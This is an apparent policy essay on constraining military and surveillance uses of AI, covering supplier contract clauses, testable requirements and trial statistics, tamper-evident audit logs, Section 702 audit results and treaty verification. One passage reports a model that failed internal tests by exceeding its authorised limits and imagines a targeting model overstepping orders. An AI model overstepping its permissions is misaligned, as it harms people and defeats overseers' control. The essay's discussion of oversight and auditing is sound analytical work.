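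EFF's argument holds for rights that belong to the public. A statutory ban covers every supplier and gives courts a law to enforce, while a contract binds only those who sign it. If one company refuses a use, the Pentagon can turn to another, or run a publicly downloadable model without negotiating use limits.

That is a reason to pass a statute, but suppliers need not wait for one. The purchased-data wording in OpenAI's contract already restricts the Pentagon more than federal statutes do, though only in its use of OpenAI's models. Suppliers also know how their products fail, and a company that expects its model to misidentify targets should not have to sell it for targeting. Contracts are most useful for limits like this, which depend on the particular product.

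### What a clause needs

Suppose a security office at an army base asks a language model to find regular visitors among all the phones near its fence, and the supplier finds out. Five parts of the contract determine what happens next.

The contract needs to define "mass surveillance" and "fully autonomous weapon", because the labels alone would not settle whether the base has broken it. For surveillance, it can borrow the model statute's test of recorded grounds for suspicion. The limit on weapons needs to be equally specific. Amodei's statement describes fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely", which would not cover Claude's reported work of ranking targets in Maven, where a person approved each strike. To prevent automatic approval, the clause has to require the person to examine evidence other than the model's output. It should also state that later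 changes in law or policy can tighten the limit but not loosen it.

The same wording has to appear in every contract in the supply chain. Claude reached the Pentagon through other companies' platforms, and a promise that one of those companies makes to Anthropic does not bind the Pentagon unless the company's contract with the Pentagon repeats it.

*Visibility.* The supplier does not need to read military secrets. The Pentagon could keep the records on its own classified systems and let cleared inspectors, who work for neither the base nor the supplier, check them against the clause. The inspectors would need to see both the analyst's question and where the phone data came from. The supplier would learn only whether a breach had occurred and what kind it was.

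The contract should include a dispute procedure, because officers at the base may believe they are responding to a specific threat, which the clause allows. Both sides should name in advance the people who can discuss a dispute within a day, and an arbitrator with a security clearance who decides within a week if they cannot agree. Until the dispute is settled, the base stops the disputed search but keeps using the model for everything else. In an emergency that threatens lives, a commander may continue the search but must report it within 24 hours. This removes the Pentagon's most reasonable objection, that an officer might have to call the company for permission during an attack.

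The supplier should promise not to withdraw or alter a deployed model without notice, even during a dispute. The Pentagon allowed 180 days to remove Claude from its systems, so a similar notice period seems fair. Amodei offered to keep the models available for as long as a transition required, which suggests that the two sides could have agreed on this point. The contract should also require testing the model for refusals before deployment, so that a doctor does not discover one during an emergency.

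Ending the contract is a poor response to most breaches. It would cut the supplier's revenue and deprive the armed forces of a tool, so both have reasons to ignore a small violation. Standard federal contracts generally require a contractor to keep working while a dispute is pending, so a supplier that wants the right to leave has to negotiate it. Smaller penalties are more credible. The supplier could suspend the security office's access, and the base would have to delete the list of visitors and everything derived from it. The Pentagon's inspector general and the congressional defence committees would receive a report. Repeated breaches would justify ending the contract.

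The contract should also bar the government from punishing a supplier for using any of these rights. But that promise may offer little protection on its own, because an official could still invoke a statute such as FASCSA. Congress could close this gap by specifying in law that refusing a contract term or using an agreed dispute procedure does not by itself make a supplier a supply chain risk.

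## Turning the limits into requirements that can be tested

A base commander, a supplier and an inspector could all accept a contract clause requiring "meaningful human control" and still disagree about whether the base had complied. The phrase describes an aim but provides no test for whether it has been met. If the inspector and the commander disagree about whether a team that approves targets meets that aim, neither can show that the other is wrong.

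### From a principle to a consequence

Engineers try to prevent such disagreements by turning the principle into a requirement, which specifies who or what must do something, and an acceptance criterion, which sets the measurable result that counts as doing it. Someone then collects evidence of the result, an examiner compares it with the criterion, and a failure has a consequence that everyone knew beforehand.

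For the hypothetical air-base gun, the chain from principle to test is short. The principle is that the people who use a weapon should understand it, and the requirement is that every crew member knows how the gun can fail. The criterion might be that each of them can describe, without notes, every fault on the engineers' list that endangers friendly aircraft. An officer from another unit examines the crew, their answers are the evidence, and a crew that fails may not switch on automatic mode. This test would take an afternoon and would have exposed the fault that nobody had told the crew about. The four properties in the Geneva group's deleted paragraph 39(c), such as predictability, would have needed the same kind of chain before anyone could check them.

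*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), written for US defence, organises this work around explicit "assurance claims". A team attaches evidence to each claim it makes about a system, from the origin of the training data to security test reports, so an examiner can challenge one claim at a time. The team keeps the claims and evidence up to date while the system is in service.

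Auditors may still disagree, though ideally they would reach the same verdict on the same evidence. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) reports that objective criteria for accepting an assurance case are hard to write. Setting a numerical threshold before the test reduces disagreement, but someone still has to judge whether the test resembled war. That judgment takes expertise, which may be scarce. Knack, Shute and Ashurst (2026), in *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, find that several factors limit both the supply of AI assurance services and the demand for them.

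### How many trials a claim needs

An army wants to claim that a drone attacks the wrong object in fewer than 1 per cent of its engagements. It runs a series of trials and sees no failure. If the true failure rate were 1 per cent, the drone would get through one trial without a failure with a probability of 0.99, and through *n* independent trials with a probability of 0.99ⁿ. The army can make its claim with 95 per cent confidence once that probability is no more than 5 per cent:

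0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system's failure rate is below 1 per cent, a tester needs 299 trials without a failure. To show that it is below 0.1 per cent, the tester needs 2,995. Dividing three by the maximum allowed failure rate gives approximately the number of trials needed.

The army can also support the 1 per cent claim with 473 trials and at most one failure, but it has to choose that plan before it starts. If it adds trials after each failure until the results look good enough, it can no longer claim 95 per cent confidence.

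Many good weapons would also fail a test with only the minimum number of trials. A drone with a true failure rate of 0.5 per cent meets the standard, yet it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. At a true rate of 0.1 per cent, the chance is 74 per cent. An army that does not want to reject good weapons has to pay for more trials.

Even a 1 per cent error rate may be too high. If a system with that rate had chosen all of the roughly 13,000 targets US forces struck in the first 38 days of the Iran war, about 130 strikes would have hit the wrong thing. But demanding a much lower rate soon makes live testing impractical. The Pentagon's test office acknowledges in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that comprehensive testing "has become challenging for many AI components".

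### Why a clean record can mislead

The calculation assumes that the trials resemble real missions, that they are independent, and that the army will use the software it tested, but each of these assumptions is often false.

An army can test many more attacks in simulation than in live trials. After 10,000 simulated attacks without a failure, it can claim a failure rate below 0.03 per cent inside the simulator. But software may rely on features of an image that people don't notice, as the wolf classifier relied on snow, so a scene that looks realistic to an engineer may be easier for the software than a real one. Simulation is therefore better at finding faults than at ruling them out. If the army has also flown 60 live trials without a failure, those trials show only that the failure rate outside the simulator is below 5 per cent.

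Correlated errors reduce the number of independent trials. Suppose the army flies 30 missions with ten engagements each and sees no failure. If errors cluster by mission, as they did with the low sun in the earlier example, the army has closer to 30 independent trials than 300, and with 30 it can show only that the failure rate is below 9.5 per cent. Another 20 engagements in the same sunshine would add almost no evidence. Testers have to vary the light, weather, terrain and enemy deception, and count each mission or place, rather than each engagement, as a trial.

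After a software update, at least some of the trials must be repeated. An army that updated a drone every month and repeated all 299 trials each time would need 3,588 trials a year, or 35,940 under the stricter standard. It could instead replay sensor recordings from earlier trials through the new software, then fly a smaller set of new missions in the conditions the update affects. The replays show whether the software has lost an ability it used to have. However, developers who know the recordings can tune the software to them, so the examiner should keep some secret.

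### Two requirements worked through

The following table applies the chain to both limits. The numbers are illustrative.

| Link | Rejecting wrong targets | Profiling only within an inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | People decide on the use of force | The army does not watch whole populations |
| Requirement | A review team can recognise and reject a wrong target at wartime pace | The system combines records about a person only after an officer has recorded grounds for suspicion and a judge has approved them |
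| Acceptance criterion | For each kind of error, the team misses at most 5 of 103 seeded errors; it rejects at most 10 per cent of correct targets | Testers find no way to obtain a profile without an approved inquiry; nobody profiles any of 299 invented people; the system completes at least 95 of 100 authorised requests |
| Evidence | Results of unannounced tests with the current software | Results of attempts to break the rule, and a search for profiles of the invented people |
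| Examiner | Testers with security clearance who work for neither the team's commander nor the supplier | An independent inspector with access to the database |
| Consequence of failure | The team stops approving the kind of target it failed on until it passes a new test | The army suspends the function, the inspector secures the evidence, and the army deletes the profiles and informs the legislature |

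*Rejecting wrong targets.* A team that misses no more than five of 103 seeded errors of one kind has shown, with 95 per cent confidence, that it rejects at least 90 per cent of errors of that kind. Requiring a separate pass for each kind is demanding. A team that really rejects 97 per cent of errors passes one test about 91 per cent of the time, but passes all of a set of four only about two times in three. A commander can allow a retest with new cases, but unlimited retests would eventually let a mediocre team pass by luck.

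The 90 per cent requirement has to come from a decision about how much harm is acceptable. If software proposes 1,000 targets a day and 2 per cent are wrong, a team that rejects 90 per cent of the errors still approves two wrong targets a day. A team that rejects 99 per cent approves one every five days, but to prove that rate it has to catch 299 seeded errors of each kind without a miss. The commander can also reduce wrong approvals by taking fewer proposals from the software. Because the figure sets how many wrong strikes the army will risk, a minister or senior commander should sign it, not a test engineer. Meeting the figure doesn't make it lawful to strike a target that the team has reason to doubt.

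Rejecting a target also requires authority. A team may find every error in a test without pressure from superiors and still approve doubtful targets when a general wants them approved. Testers can include cases where a superior asks why the approval is taking so long. They can also find out what happened to officers who refused targets in the past.

*Profiling only within an inquiry.* The system should pass only if there is no known way around this rule. A failure rate is the wrong criterion when people are trying to get around it. If the system blocks 2,994 improper requests and allows one, the rate is tiny, but anyone who learns how that request worked can repeat it for the whole population. Testers should try indirect routes on a copy of the system that contains only invented people. They might ask for every phone that spends the night at a particular address, export raw records and combine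 them elsewhere, or have a language model "summarise" everything linked to a number plate.

To check what staff do with the real system, which the test on the copy does not show, the inspector can add 299 invented people to the live database, complete with phones, cars and social media posts. No inquiry can properly cover someone who doesn't exist, so a profile of one of them is strong evidence of a breach. If an agency profiled 1 per cent of the population at random, it would have just under a 5 per cent chance of missing all 299, by the same arithmetic as for the drone. The inspector needs a technical block to keep the invented people off target lists, because an address given to one of them may belong to a real family.

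This method works against indiscriminate profiling but poorly against selective profiling. If an agency profiled only the 2,000 worshippers at one mosque, the inspector would detect nothing unless some of the invented people appeared to worship there. The inspector should therefore also draw real profiles at random and check the recorded grounds for each. If all 299 profiles in a sample have proper grounds, probably fewer than 1 per cent of all profiles lack them, but that could still mean up to 10,000 improper profiles in a system of a million. Neither method would detect a copy of the data that staff keep on another system.

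### What the existing standards ask for

Most existing standards prescribe a process and leave the pass mark to the organisation that follows them. The clearest example is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936. *AI in defence*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes it as the main British framework for responsible military AI. Under JSP 936, teams must define performance targets and show that the system meets them, with confidence that matches the risk of failure. They must test the system at the limits of its intended conditions, and must not adopt AI when its safety is too uncertain. If a system in use behaves outside acceptable bounds, they must withdraw it until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it. Each major part of the ministry must also provide a yearly statement of ethical assurance with auditable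 evidence.

JSP 936 explicitly leaves out a scale of dependability. The directive covers both personnel software and weapons, so one number for everything would make little sense. But without a scale, an auditor could object if a team set no target, yet would struggle to show that a target was too low. The directive could fix this by requiring someone outside the project to approve each team's target before testing begins.

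Machine learning makes that number more important. In ordinary software, engineers can trace a requirement to the code that fulfils it. JSP 936 acknowledges that this link often breaks when the behaviour comes from training data, so examiners have to rely more on results. In its November 2024 cover note, the ministry called the directive an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many supporting tools were unfinished. The ministry promised to review the directive at least every two years, which made a review due by November 2026. The UK's Defence AI Centre has also published a handbook for practitioners, which Burges Salmon, another law firm, considers an important indication of the evidence the ministry expects from suppliers.

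The Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit also focuses on process. *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, by the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), lists six activities, from setting foundations to continuous monitoring. The toolkit directs users to software for each assessment. Most of this software is open-source, and the office does not endorse it.

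US test guidance is more detailed about what testers should examine. A DoD manual (2024) sets procedures for operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. DoD's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook for tests during development, includes "calibrated trust", meaning that users rely on a system only as much as its performance justifies. Reviewers who relied on 20-second checks of a fallible list would do badly on a test of calibrated trust. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) works through a fictional targeting programme and finds that advice on AI-specific metrics comes from supplementary guidance. The core testing guidance for software programmes does not fully include this advice, so a team that reads only the core guidance could miss it.

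The Pentagon office that promotes responsible AI is also understaffed. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found only three of its ten authorised posts filled in February 2026. By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible-AI plan were still incomplete. The department accepted the GAO's recommendations to fix the staffing and give its working council a charter, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. But officials had told the GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a restructuring.

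NATO began work on a certification standard for responsible AI in February 2023 and planned to finish it that year, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023). JSP 936 described the standard as under development in November 2024, and NATO does not appear to have published it since. NATO tells its bodies to comply with it "once issued".

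One advantage of civilian standards is that suppliers may already use them. IEEE 7000, published by the engineering association IEEE in 2021, describes how designers can identify ethical values and turn them into system requirements, which is the first step towards a test. Unlike most such standards, its companion IEEE 7001 defines levels of transparency that an assessor can test. However, a system might reach a high level by clearly explaining every mistake to investigators while still making many mistakes. In 2025, Brazil submitted a paper to the UN expert group on using another IEEE standard, a shared vocabulary for ethical robotics, to help build confidence between states. The vocabulary would help states compare weapons, but it does not define a test that the weapons must pass.

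ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including policies, risk assessments and internal audits. An outside body can certify that an organisation meets them. The certificate is evidence that a drone manufacturer has a system for managing risk, but it does not show how often the drone mistakes a bus for an army lorry.

Civilian public services have the same gap. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) examines 37 British and EU documents and finds that they call for testing and oversight but leave important choices about measures and thresholds to suppliers and public bodies. A drafter can therefore use these standards for the process, but has to specify the measures and thresholds.

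### Whether frontier models are reliable enough to kill

Amodei argued that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, were not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance*, an article from the British industry body techUK, says that he and the US government had "no shared basis" for settling the question. Neither side had publicly named an acceptable failure rate, the conditions in which it should hold or an examiner both would trust.

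The limited public evidence from 2026 supports Amodei. A weapon has to recognise its target, and in the Vals test the worst general-purpose model mistook the school in Minab for a military site in more than half of its trials, far above any error rate an army could defend. But repeated trials with pictures of one site are highly correlated, so they are weak evidence of performance elsewhere, and a classifier trained on military imagery might do better.

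A weapon also has to stay within its orders. In September 2026 Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of a new model. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. Companies rarely give up a product launch without good reason, so this is stronger evidence than a general warning about AI. The model was also newer than the one OpenAI was selling, so this reliability does not automatically improve with each generation. Outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short without the failure rate or the test conditions.

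How much this matters for a weapon depends on what the model does in it. Many autonomous drones need only a small image classifier, which does not interpret orders and so cannot exceed them in the same way. Its typical mistake is to misclassify an object, such as labelling a bus as a lorry. Engineers can also enforce some limits outside the AI, for example with a separate circuit that disarms the warhead beyond a fixed boundary, regardless of the model's output.

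The result is more relevant to a frontier model that plans attacks or assigns targets to a swarm. The model's authorised scope is then the area, target types and maximum number of engagements set in the order. A model that oversteps its permissions in an office network might also send drones into a district the order excluded. No public test shows how often this would happen, and an army that wanted to use a model this way would have to test for it.

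Defenders of autonomy can fairly ask for a comparison with soldiers, who also make mistakes. JSP 936 allows a team to argue that AI carries no more risk than the people it replaces. To make that argument, the army would need to measure both under the same conditions. It should also consider how the errors are distributed, because a fault in a model can appear on the same day in every drone that runs it, unlike the mistakes of one exhausted crew.

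Armies currently have no good public basis for letting a frontier model kill without a person's approval, because nobody has publicly shown that such a model is reliable. Whoever wants to deploy one should have to show this. The same argument does not apply to every autonomous weapon, since a gun that shoots down missiles over an empty sea has a much easier task and needs no frontier model. The revised US targeting doctrine recognises that AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but, according to NDTV, does not provide them.

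### Good scores without good decisions

If a rule requires ten minutes of review for each target, an officer can open the file, wait ten minutes without reading it and click to approve, and the record will show compliance. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to lose its value once people have to meet it.

The remedy is to base the pass mark on outcomes and treat review time as a warning sign. An officer cannot reject a school planted among the proposed targets just by waiting. Outcomes are harder to fake than review time, but a badly chosen one can still be abused. Officers who must reject 5 per cent of proposals could pick them at random, so the criterion above also limits the share of correct targets that a team may reject.

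Test designers, too, can raise a score by choosing which cases count. *Beyond accuracy* found that excluding disputed questions raised the reported accuracy of AI output. Suppose a test uses 100 aerial images whose true content the testers know from visiting the sites. Analysts who see only the images agree about 80 of them and disagree about 20. If the software is right about 76 of the 80 and 10 of the 20, its accuracy is 86 per cent, but leaving out the disputed images raises it to 95 per cent. An officer most needs help with the disputed images. The criterion has to state before the test which cases count.

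### Keeping weaknesses from an enemy

Armed forces have a legitimate reason to classify detailed scores and test conditions, because an enemy could exploit a known weakness. They can still publish the requirement, the examiner's role, the consequence of failing the test and whether the weapon passed. Inspectors and legislators with security clearance can see the rest.

The public then has to trust that a secret threshold is strict enough. Publishing a legal minimum reduces that problem. If the law requires review teams to reject at least 90 per cent of wrong targets, an enemy does not learn whether a particular team rejects 91 or 99 per cent, or which errors it misses. The objection hardly applies to the surveillance limit, because an enemy gains nothing from knowing that an army allows no unauthorised profiles. The technical details of a loophole should still stay secret until engineers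 have closed it.

### Judgements that have no pass mark

Proportionality is the hardest duty to measure, because the law sets no figure for excessive harm and leaves the judgement to the commander. A fixed limit could make matters worse, since a commander allowed to risk up to ten civilian lives might treat any number up to ten as acceptable.

An examiner can still test the estimates that go into the judgement. Suppose staff predicted 100 civilian deaths from 50 strikes and investigators later counted 260. The estimates were badly wrong, whatever weight commanders gave to each life. A criterion could require the army to compare predictions with results every month and suspend any estimation method that repeatedly produces figures far too low.

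Examiners can also check whether officers' judgement responds to the facts by giving some officers a proposed strike with two civilians nearby and comparable officers the same file with 40. If both groups approve at the same rate, the number of civilians is not affecting their decisions. Nobody has to say in advance which strikes are proportionate. The test would not catch officers who consistently place too little value on civilian lives, because their approvals might still fall as the number rises. Superiors, lawyers and courts have to judge whether officers give those lives enough weight, and they can do so only if they know what the officers believed about the target and the people near it.

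## Keeping records and auditing military systems

A year after a strike, nobody can reliably determine what an officer believed about the target unless someone recorded it at the time. The people who reviewed the school in Minab documented each step, yet the public still does not know whether any of them opened a recent photograph. To be able to answer such questions, an army has to decide beforehand what its records will contain.

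### What to record

For one targeting decision, an auditor needs the following:

| Part of the record | What an auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Software version and settings, including any score cut-off | Whether testers had examined this version, and whether someone had lowered the cut-off |
| Inputs, with the date of each | Whether the target came from an old database entry |
| The software's recommendation and score | How often officers disagree with the software |
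| What the officer opened, and for how long | Whether the officer saw the evidence or only a name and a score |
| The decision, its time and the people responsible | Who could have refused |
| The reasons, in the officer's own words | What the officer believed about the target and the people nearby |
| The outcome, including civilian harm | Whether the estimates were right |

The log has to include the targets officers rejected, or nobody can calculate a rejection rate. Nobody approves an autonomous weapon's individual targets, so its log should contain the limits the commander set for the mission and the time and place of each engagement.

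The record of a search of personal data should include who ran the search, who approved it, whom they searched for, the legal ground and the facts behind it, what the search returned, and what anyone later did with the result. Without that last item, an auditor could not tell that a name from a phone database had ended up on a target list. If a language model ran the searches, the log should also include the analyst's question and every search the model made to answer it.

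When FBI staff search for an American in messages collected under Section 702, the programme aimed at foreigners abroad, US law requires the bureau to record the search term, the date, the searcher and a written statement of the facts that justify the search. The fullest public account is the Justice Department inspector general's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025). With only those four items, an auditor could tell that a search was improper, but not whether it had harmed anyone.

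From 2019, FBI staff could choose their justification for a search from a menu. In 2021 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which supervises the programme, questioned whether a menu choice amounted to a statement of facts, and the FBI began to require free text. Since September 2023, staff have had to write the justification before they search, so the results cannot influence what they write. An officer who approves targets should likewise write down the reasons before the strike.

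### How a log can reveal tampering

After a bad strike, someone may be tempted to edit the record. A hash, which is a short code computed from a file, makes such edits detectable. The same file always gives the same code, but changing a single character gives a completely different one. With a secure method, nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same code.

In a hash-linked log, the program computes each new code from the new record together with the previous code:

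new hash = H(new record + previous hash)

H is the hash method, and the plus sign means joining the two texts. The codes in the following example are invented and much shorter than real ones.

1. At 09:00 an officer approves target A without opening the photograph. The program computes 7f3a from this record.
2. At 09:04 the officer rejects target B. The program joins this record to 7f3a and computes c219.
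3. At 09:10 the officer approves target C. The program joins this record to c219 and computes 05be.
4. The system sends 05be to an inspector outside the chain of command.

Target A turns out to be a school, and someone changes the first record to say that the officer did open the photograph. That record no longer produces 7f3a, so the second and third codes no longer match either. A forger who controls the whole system can recompute all three codes so that the log looks consistent, but it will end in a different code. The inspector still holds 05be and can tell that someone changed the log. The inspector can detect a deleted or inserted record in the same way.

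The inspector never has to see the records, so the army gives up little secrecy. But staff can secretly rewrite anything they have recorded since the system last sent out a code. If it sends one every midnight, they have up to a day to make changes, so it should send one every few minutes. Frequent codes also help narrow down when the altered record was made. The log cannot restore the original text, so the army needs a separate copy.

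Hash-linking protects log entries from later changes, whether or not the entries are true. One FBI employee labelled a search for an American as a search for a foreigner so that they could see the results without writing a justification. A hash-linked log would have preserved that false label.

Auditors cannot find an action that the system never recorded. Since 2014 the FBI's main Section 702 database has had a filter that lets staff pick out one participant's messages from a set of results, but the system did not log its use. Justice Department lawyers noticed the filter in August 2024 during a review of a field office, and concluded that each use counted as a new search. The FBI switched it off until engineers had made it record every use, but nobody can count how often staff used it before then. *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), by the staff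 of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, describes the risk to privacy as minimal because the filter almost always showed messages that the first search had already returned. Even so, some of these searches were probably for Americans, and auditors could not have found them in the log.

The best check for missing entries is a count that the logging system does not control. An auditor can compare the number of recorded engagements with the number of missiles no longer in storage, or the recorded purchases of phone data with a broker's invoices.

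### Who can audit

An auditor needs access to the records, independence from the people who made them and some power to act on the findings. Each possible auditor lacks at least one of these to some extent.

| Auditor | Access | Independence | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector general of a department | Wide access to files and staff | Works inside the department; the president can dismiss them | Publishes findings and recommends changes |
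| Legislative committee | Classified briefings; can demand documents | Separate from the government, but members may protect their own party | Can change the law or cut funds |
| Special court | Mostly what the government reports to it | Judges whom the president can't dismiss | Can refuse to approve a programme or set conditions |
| Privacy board | Classified files within its remit | The president appoints its members | Reports and recommends |
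| Supplier's staff with security clearance | What passes through the supplier's product | Their employer wants to keep the contract | Can suspend the service if the contract allows it |
| Foreign inspectors | What a treaty permits | Independent of the army, but not always of its rivals | Report a breach to other states |

Another weakness of the Pentagon's inspector general is that the defence secretary can stop an audit on national security grounds, though Congress must receive an explanation. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the inspector general and more than a dozen others. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

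Several of the bodies that oversee surveillance have also lost staff or independence. When DOJ OIG (2025) published its review of the FBI in October 2025, the office had only an acting head. The privacy board had only one member in April 2026, so it had no quorum and could not vote on its staff's report. The FBI set up an internal audit office in 2020 but has never fully staffed it. In March 2025 the audit office's employees learned that it would lose its independent status, and its head resigned the following month. About seven auditors now work within another division.

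The inspector general's review also shows the limits of the office's access. Dan Bongino, then the FBI's deputy director, had to approve searches concerning politicians and journalists, and he declined a voluntary interview. The office decided not to try to compel him, mainly because his time in the job had barely overlapped with the period under review.

The surveillance court still operates, but the public cannot see all of its findings. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, a critical commentary, cites press reports of an undisclosed 2026 ruling. The court reportedly criticised the government for using filter tools to search for Americans without logging the searches. If the reports are right, the problem went beyond the one filter the FBI repaired.

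Congress has the strongest powers, and Democrats will control its committees from January, but that does not guarantee stricter oversight. Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026) reports that Jim Himes, the Democrat who will lead the House Intelligence Committee, has urged Republicans to renew Section 702 before his party takes over.

Self-reporting by staff is a poor substitute for outside auditors. GAO (2026) examined FBI assessments, a form of inquiry outside Section 702, and found that the bureau relies on staff to report their own breaches of the rules. The FBI said this probably undercounts the breaches.

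### What audits of Section 702 searches found

The Justice Department's review of FBI searches of Section 702 data is the best public example of a long-running audit of a secret system. From about 2016, its lawyers found a rising number of improper searches in the samples they reviewed. Many came from "batch jobs", in which one employee runs a long list of names under a single justification. One batch covered more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The lawyers have to report every breach to the surveillance court, and in 2018 the court found that the FBI's practice violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment.

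A 2024 law required the Justice Department to check, within 180 days, every search that the FBI labels as being for an American. An FBI lawyer usually approves each search beforehand, and an FBI auditor and a Justice Department lawyer examine it separately afterwards. The department's lawyers cannot enter the FBI's systems. They receive a weekly log and ask the bureau for any other information they need.

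DOJ OIG gives these results for the first year:

| What the lawyers reviewed | Searches | Improper | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every search that the FBI labelled as being for an American | 9,089 | 127 | 1.4% |
| A random sample of other searches | 498 | 4 | 0.8% |
| Other searches by 18 field offices and one headquarters division | 10,667 | 149 | 1.4% |

Most of the 127 errors were minor. In 37 cases someone had mistyped the search term, and in 49 the searcher had not obtained a lawyer's approval. Only 18 searches, 0.2 per cent of the total, were run without enough facts to suggest they would find foreign intelligence. This is a great improvement on the years of mass batch jobs, though the inspector general warned that one year was too short to show that the improvement would last.

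Officials quote several compliance rates, depending on what they count. Counting all 127 improper searches gives a rate of 98.6 per cent, while counting only breaches of the main legal test gives 99.3 per cent. *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a government fact sheet, puts the rate at 98.9 per cent, and the FBI's director has told Congress that it is over 99 per cent. None of these figures includes searches that the system failed to log.

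The figures also do not independently confirm one another. The inspector general relied on the Justice Department's lawyers rather than examining individual searches, and the lawyers relied on the FBI's logs. The privacy board's staff cited the inspector general. An error in the logs would appear in all three reports, much as the old entry on the Minab school got past three dozen reviewers.

Another weakness is that the "check of every search" depends on each searcher choosing the right label, because only searches that the FBI marks as being for Americans get the full check. Among the 11,165 other searches in the table, the lawyers found 66 that were for Americans, or 0.6 per cent. One employee who used outdated guidance accounted for 37 of them.

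The audits led to changes in the software as well as the rules. FBI systems used to include Section 702 data in a search unless the user excluded it, so staff often searched it without knowing. Since 2021, staff have had to choose to include it. Searches for Americans fell from about 3.2 million in the first half of that year to 223,000 in the second. Almost all of the earlier searches came from a few batches that one employee ran to find possible victims of Russian hackers, so the new default does not explain the whole drop.

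The evidence for prior approval of batches is clearer. Between 2019 and 2021, batch jobs produced tens of thousands of improper searches. Since September 2023, when the FBI began requiring a lawyer's approval for every batch, reviewers have found only a few. The bureau also introduced penalties in 2023. By November 2024 it had decided more than 800 cases, found negligence in six, and referred one employee for suspected deliberate or reckless misconduct.

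Auditing can also discourage proper searches. Some FBI staff call losing access after a mistake "FISA jail", and several officials fear that colleagues now miss threats because they avoid searching. Nobody has studied whether this explains the long fall in searches. PCLOB reports anecdotal evidence from the Justice Department that staff may be reading through the data by hand instead, which would be slow and might leave no search for an auditor to review. Many of the officials wanted a practice system where staff could learn without risking a breach.

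The 2024 law's audit requirement was due to end by 20 April 2026. The FBI's director says the bureau has a "continuous double audit", so the audits may have continued after the requirement ended. According to *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* in the newsletter Banner and Backbone, a bill that the House passed in April would require the office of the Director of National Intelligence to conduct monthly reviews of every FBI search for an American. It would also make knowing violations a crime. In June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the bill.

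### What a random sample misses

Auditors can check every search only when there are few. At ten minutes each, 9,089 searches take about 1,500 hours to check, which is less than a year's work for one auditor. The FBI ran almost three million searches for Americans in the year to November 2021, which would have taken about 290 auditors a year to check at the same pace. The number of searches could rise to that level again if language models run dozens to answer one question.

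The usual alternative is to check a random sample. Suppose an agency runs 100,000 searches in a year and an auditor examines 300 of them. If 1 per cent of all searches are improper, the sample has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one improper search, by the same arithmetic as for the drone trials.

If only ten of the 100,000 are improper, each of the ten has a 0.3 per cent chance of being in the sample, and the chance of including at least one falls to

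1 − 0.997¹⁰ ≈ 3 per cent.

The auditor would have to examine about 26,000 searches to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the ten. A random sample can therefore reveal a widespread bad habit, but it will usually miss an official who looks up ten political opponents.

Even the 95 per cent chance depends on the auditor recognising every improper search they review. If half of the improper searches have a plausible false justification, the chance of finding at least one falls to 78 per cent.

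Breaches also cluster. PCLOB reports that 5.29 per cent of the FBI searches that reviewers examined for one six-month period were improper, largely because one analyst had misunderstood the rules. Without that analyst, the figure would have been 1.61 per cent, so reviewers who skipped the analyst's office would have thought the problem less than a third of its actual size. An auditor should therefore sample searches from every office and, where possible, from every user.

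An auditor looking for rare but serious abuse does better to start with the searches most likely to contain it. Suppose that 2,000 of the 100,000 searches concern politicians, journalists or religious leaders, and that all ten improper ones are among them. Checking 300 of those 2,000 at random gives an 80 per cent chance of finding at least one improper search, and checking all 2,000 finds all ten. This works only if the searchers have labelled their searches correctly, so the auditor should also compare the search terms with an outside list of candidates and reporters. A smaller random sample of the other searches is still useful for finding unexpected abuses.

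### Verification between states

Armies that have promised to keep people in control have little reason to trust each other's logs. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013), written for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, describes how a treaty body might check that armies keep this promise under a treaty that requires a human decision for each use of force.

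Some drones find and track targets themselves and wait for a person's order to fire. Removing the wait may take only a change of software. Gubrud and Altmann consider it "virtually impossible" to verify that a weapon has no hidden autonomous option, and expect states to reject such an intrusive inspection anyway. They would instead check afterwards whether a person had controlled a particular attack:

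1. The operator and the commander identify themselves with codes, possibly stored on physical keys without which the weapon will not work.
2. The control console records what the operator saw, the commands it received and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. The state keeps this record.
3. A device on the console stores a hash of the record from the moments up to and including the order to fire, together with the time. The device is called a "glass box" because its design is public.
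4. The console sends the hash and time to a second glass box on the weapon, which separately records when the weapon fires.
5. Inspectors from the treaty body visit periodically, check the boxes and copy the codes.
6. If a strike looks suspicious, the treaty body asks the state for its record and checks that it matches the hash.

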